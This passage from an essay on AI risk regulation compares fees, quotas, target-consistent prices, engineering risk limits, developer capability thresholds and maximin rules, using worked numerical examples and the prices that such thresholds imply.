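Suppose a developer offers biologists a model without the usual filters on virology. The regulator expects 10,000 people to sign up at a fee of $10,000 a year, and considers that the right number. But if access is worth $5,000 more to each person than the regulator expects, 20,000 people will sign up, and if it is worth $5,000 less, nobody will.

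If each user adds $10,000 of expected harm, the fee works perfectly, because people sign up only when access is worth more to them than the harm they add. A fixed quota of 10,000 places excludes some of those people when demand is high, and admits people who gain less than the harm they add when demand is low. On average, the quota's outcome is $25 million worse than the fee's.

Now suppose that the harm from one more user rises steadily, from almost nothing for the first to $10,000 for the 10,000th and $20,000 for the 20,000th. Under the fee, far too many people get access when demand is high and far too few when it is low. The number is still wrong under the quota, but by less, and the quota does better than the fee by $25 million on average.

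Weitzman's formula covers both cases:

advantage of a fee = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ is the typical error in the regulator's estimate of what access is worth. With each extra user, the value of access falls by c and the harm from adding another user rises by b. In the example, σ is $5,000, c is 50 cents, and b is zero in the first case and $1 in the second.

If damages rise sharply at a threshold, b is very large near it, which favors a limit. For example, if the companies that screen DNA orders could handle at most 12,000 users, a limit of 10,000 would be much safer than a fee at which 20,000 might sign up.

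This argument requires the regulator to know roughly where the threshold is, but AI analysts can seldom locate a threshold even when they suspect that one exists. Suppose that crossing it would cause $10 billion of harm, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10,000 and 110,000 users. Each extra user in that range then adds the same $100,000 of expected harm, so a fee works well again.

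Limits also become harder to enforce over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone has demonstrated it. As the cost falls, the number of people who want the capability increasingly exceeds the number the authorities will tolerate. In the example, high demand raises the value of the last place under the quota from $10,000 to $15,000, which also increases the reward for getting around the quota. People would try to evade a fee too, but higher demand alone wouldn't increase the reward for evading it.

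### Setting the target first

The economists Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argued in 2022 that standard climate models handle extreme risks too poorly to produce a reliable social cost of carbon. They proposed that governments choose a temperature limit from the scientific evidence, then find the carbon price and other policies that achieve it at a reasonable cost. A commission led by Stern and Stiglitz had used this approach in 2017. It concluded that meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goal required a price of $40 to $80 per ton of carbon dioxide by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030, alongside other policies.

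A target-consistent price reflects the cost of the last cut needed to reach the target, not the damage from a ton of emissions. Suppose AI creates a 5 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and a government wants to lower it to 1 in 10,000. Better filters would cut the chance by 2 in 10,000 for $1 billion, staged testing by another 1 in 10,000 for $2 billion, and more secure hosting by another 1 in 10,000 for $5 billion. The target requires all three, and developers will adopt the last one only if the charge is at least $5 billion per 1 in 10,000, or $50 million for each one-in-a-million chance. If more secure hosting cost only $3 billion, the price would fall to $30 million, even though a catastrophe would be just as bad.

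This approach needs neither a damage function nor a value of γ, which is an advantage for losses that nobody has experienced. It still requires probabilities, because the government has to know how much risk each safeguard removes and how much remains. AI analysts also have no way to convert a tolerable risk into a number of releases, as climate scientists do when they convert a temperature limit into an emissions budget.

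A regulator can instead fix how much society will give up and then reduce the risk as far as possible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. In the baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

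At both levels of risk, this policy comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. People who disagree about the danger could therefore agree on the policy, if they accept the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves.

### Acceptable risk in nuclear plants and dams

Engineers who design dangerous structures often have to keep the risk below a limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces such limits to the Cold War, when analysts first assessed the risks of nuclear systems, and notes that governments have not agreed on a limit for AI.

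A limit on each person's risk does little to control total deaths when everyone is exposed. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' existing risk of sudden accidental death. The added risk allowed was about 1 in 2 million a year. If an AI system exposed all 340 million Americans to the same added risk, it would kill an average of 170 people a year.

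Dam engineers therefore also limit the chance of many deaths at once. On a line that they commonly use, a failure that kills ten or more people may have a yearly chance of up to 1 in 10,000, and one that kills a hundred or more may have a chance of up to 1 in 100,000. The tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so this line is roughly risk-neutral. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants use a steeper one:

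yearly chance of N or more deaths ≤ 1 / (1,000 × N²)

| Deaths, at least | Dam line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 100,000 (line extended) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

On the Dutch line, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer, so each death in it counts about ten times as much. This is a form of risk aversion without a utility function. The exponent of 2 sets the degree of risk aversion, much as γ does, and officials had to choose it by judgment too.

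Neither line helps much with the largest AI risks. The median biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, which is already 300,000 times the 1 in 100 million that the extended dam line would permit. A regulator would have to apply the line to the risk that one release adds, and no forecaster can reliably recognize a chance that small.

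Engineers apply these limits to one dam or plant at a time, but a regulator could also limit the total risk from AI. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly risk ceiling. The regulator would still have to consider how long such a ceiling applies, since a risk of 0.01% a month adds up to about 1.2% over ten years.

### The thresholds that AI developers use

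AI developers mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the release of a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's 2025 policy has a similar threshold for helping people who have basic technical training. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers to help that would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

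OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's original 2023 policy used similar numbers to illustrate a catastrophe. But none of these documents specifies how likely such harm must be before the company holds a model back. Google DeepMind's reference to expected harm comes closest, but it gives no number for the probability or the size of the harm.

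A developer can therefore test whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the laboratory trial with novices showed, without knowing whether the added risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The rules for responding when a release goes wrong are less developed. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no consistent approach to escalation in companies' frameworks and no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

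For internal systems, Mehta would replace the single threshold with a sliding scale, modeled on the rule that banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. A model with a wide reach, little testing or unreliable behavior would face tighter network isolation, slower deployment and more audits. Mehta weights hours of testing by the testers' independence and access, so 1,000 hours by independent testers who can only send the model prompts would count as 200. The controls would also tighten whenever capabilities across the industry were advancing quickly. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and the scheme does not convert its scores into a probability of harm or a sum of money.

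### Planning for the worst case

A maximin rule needs no probabilities. The regulator finds the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If releasing a model might cost half of US consumption, while withholding it would cost at most $1.5 billion in lost benefits, the regulator withholds it.

The main objection to maximin is that its answer stays the same however unlikely the disaster is. At a probability of 1 in a trillion, the expected loss from this release is $10, and maximin still forbids it. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone who lived by the rule could not take a much better job in another city if it meant flying there, because the plane might crash. Withholding a model can also have a terrible worst case, if the model would have helped to stop an epidemic. Maximin then gives no clear answer, or favors the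 option whose critics have imagined the less severe disaster.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in 2006, building on John Rawls. He would use maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. He also required the feared outcomes to be realistic, which answers Harsanyi's objection. Some AI releases may meet most of these conditions, but few meet the condition about gains. A slightly better chatbot might meet it, since hardly anyone would risk a disaster for one, but a model that could cure common cancers would not.

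### The price implied by a threshold

Blocking a release implies a price on catastrophe, even though many people who prefer thresholds dislike setting one. The regulator gives up the release's benefits in exchange for less risk, and anyone who knows both amounts can calculate the price.

Suppose a regulator blocks any release that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. A release at the limit would cause ten deaths on average. Blocking a release just above the limit that would bring $2 billion in benefits is justified only if avoiding each death is worth at least $200 million, which is 20 times the $10 million that, according to Gilson, the federal government generally uses. Allowing a release just below the limit that would bring only $20 million in benefits is justified only if avoiding each death is worth $2 million or less.

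The same threshold therefore implies very different prices for different releases. A regulator might justify the $200 million price by an extra aversion to mass death, but could not then justify the $2 million price.

A capability threshold also implies a price once a forecast links the capability to a risk. On the curve from Parry and colleagues' forecasters, raising novices' success in the laboratory from 5% to 25% adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a large outbreak. If such an outbreak kills 100,000 people, the added risk amounts to an average of 400 deaths a year. Suppose a developer sets its threshold just above 25% and releases a model just below it that brings $1 billion a year in benefits. The developer is then accepting those deaths at about $2.5 million each. If each death were valued at $10 million, the deaths would cost $4 billion a year and the release would not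 be worthwhile.

Even Gan's cap on lost services implies a price, because it determines how much service society gives up for the last reduction in risk. The lack of a past catastrophe is not a good reason to avoid stating a price, since insurers already put figures on the US Treasury's hypothetical terrorist attacks.

There is still a good argument for a risk limit that doesn't depend on benefits. A developer would gain nothing under it by exaggerating its model's benefits, whereas under a risk-neutral price, a developer that persuaded the regulator its model was worth $1 trillion could justify a 1 in 10 chance of destroying half of US consumption. People may also believe that a company has no right to expose strangers to such a risk, whatever the benefits, and calculating implied prices doesn't refute that belief. A regulator can keep a limit for these reasons and still publish the implied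 price of each decision, so that the public can see when the limit blocks large benefits for little safety, or allows many expected deaths for little benefit.
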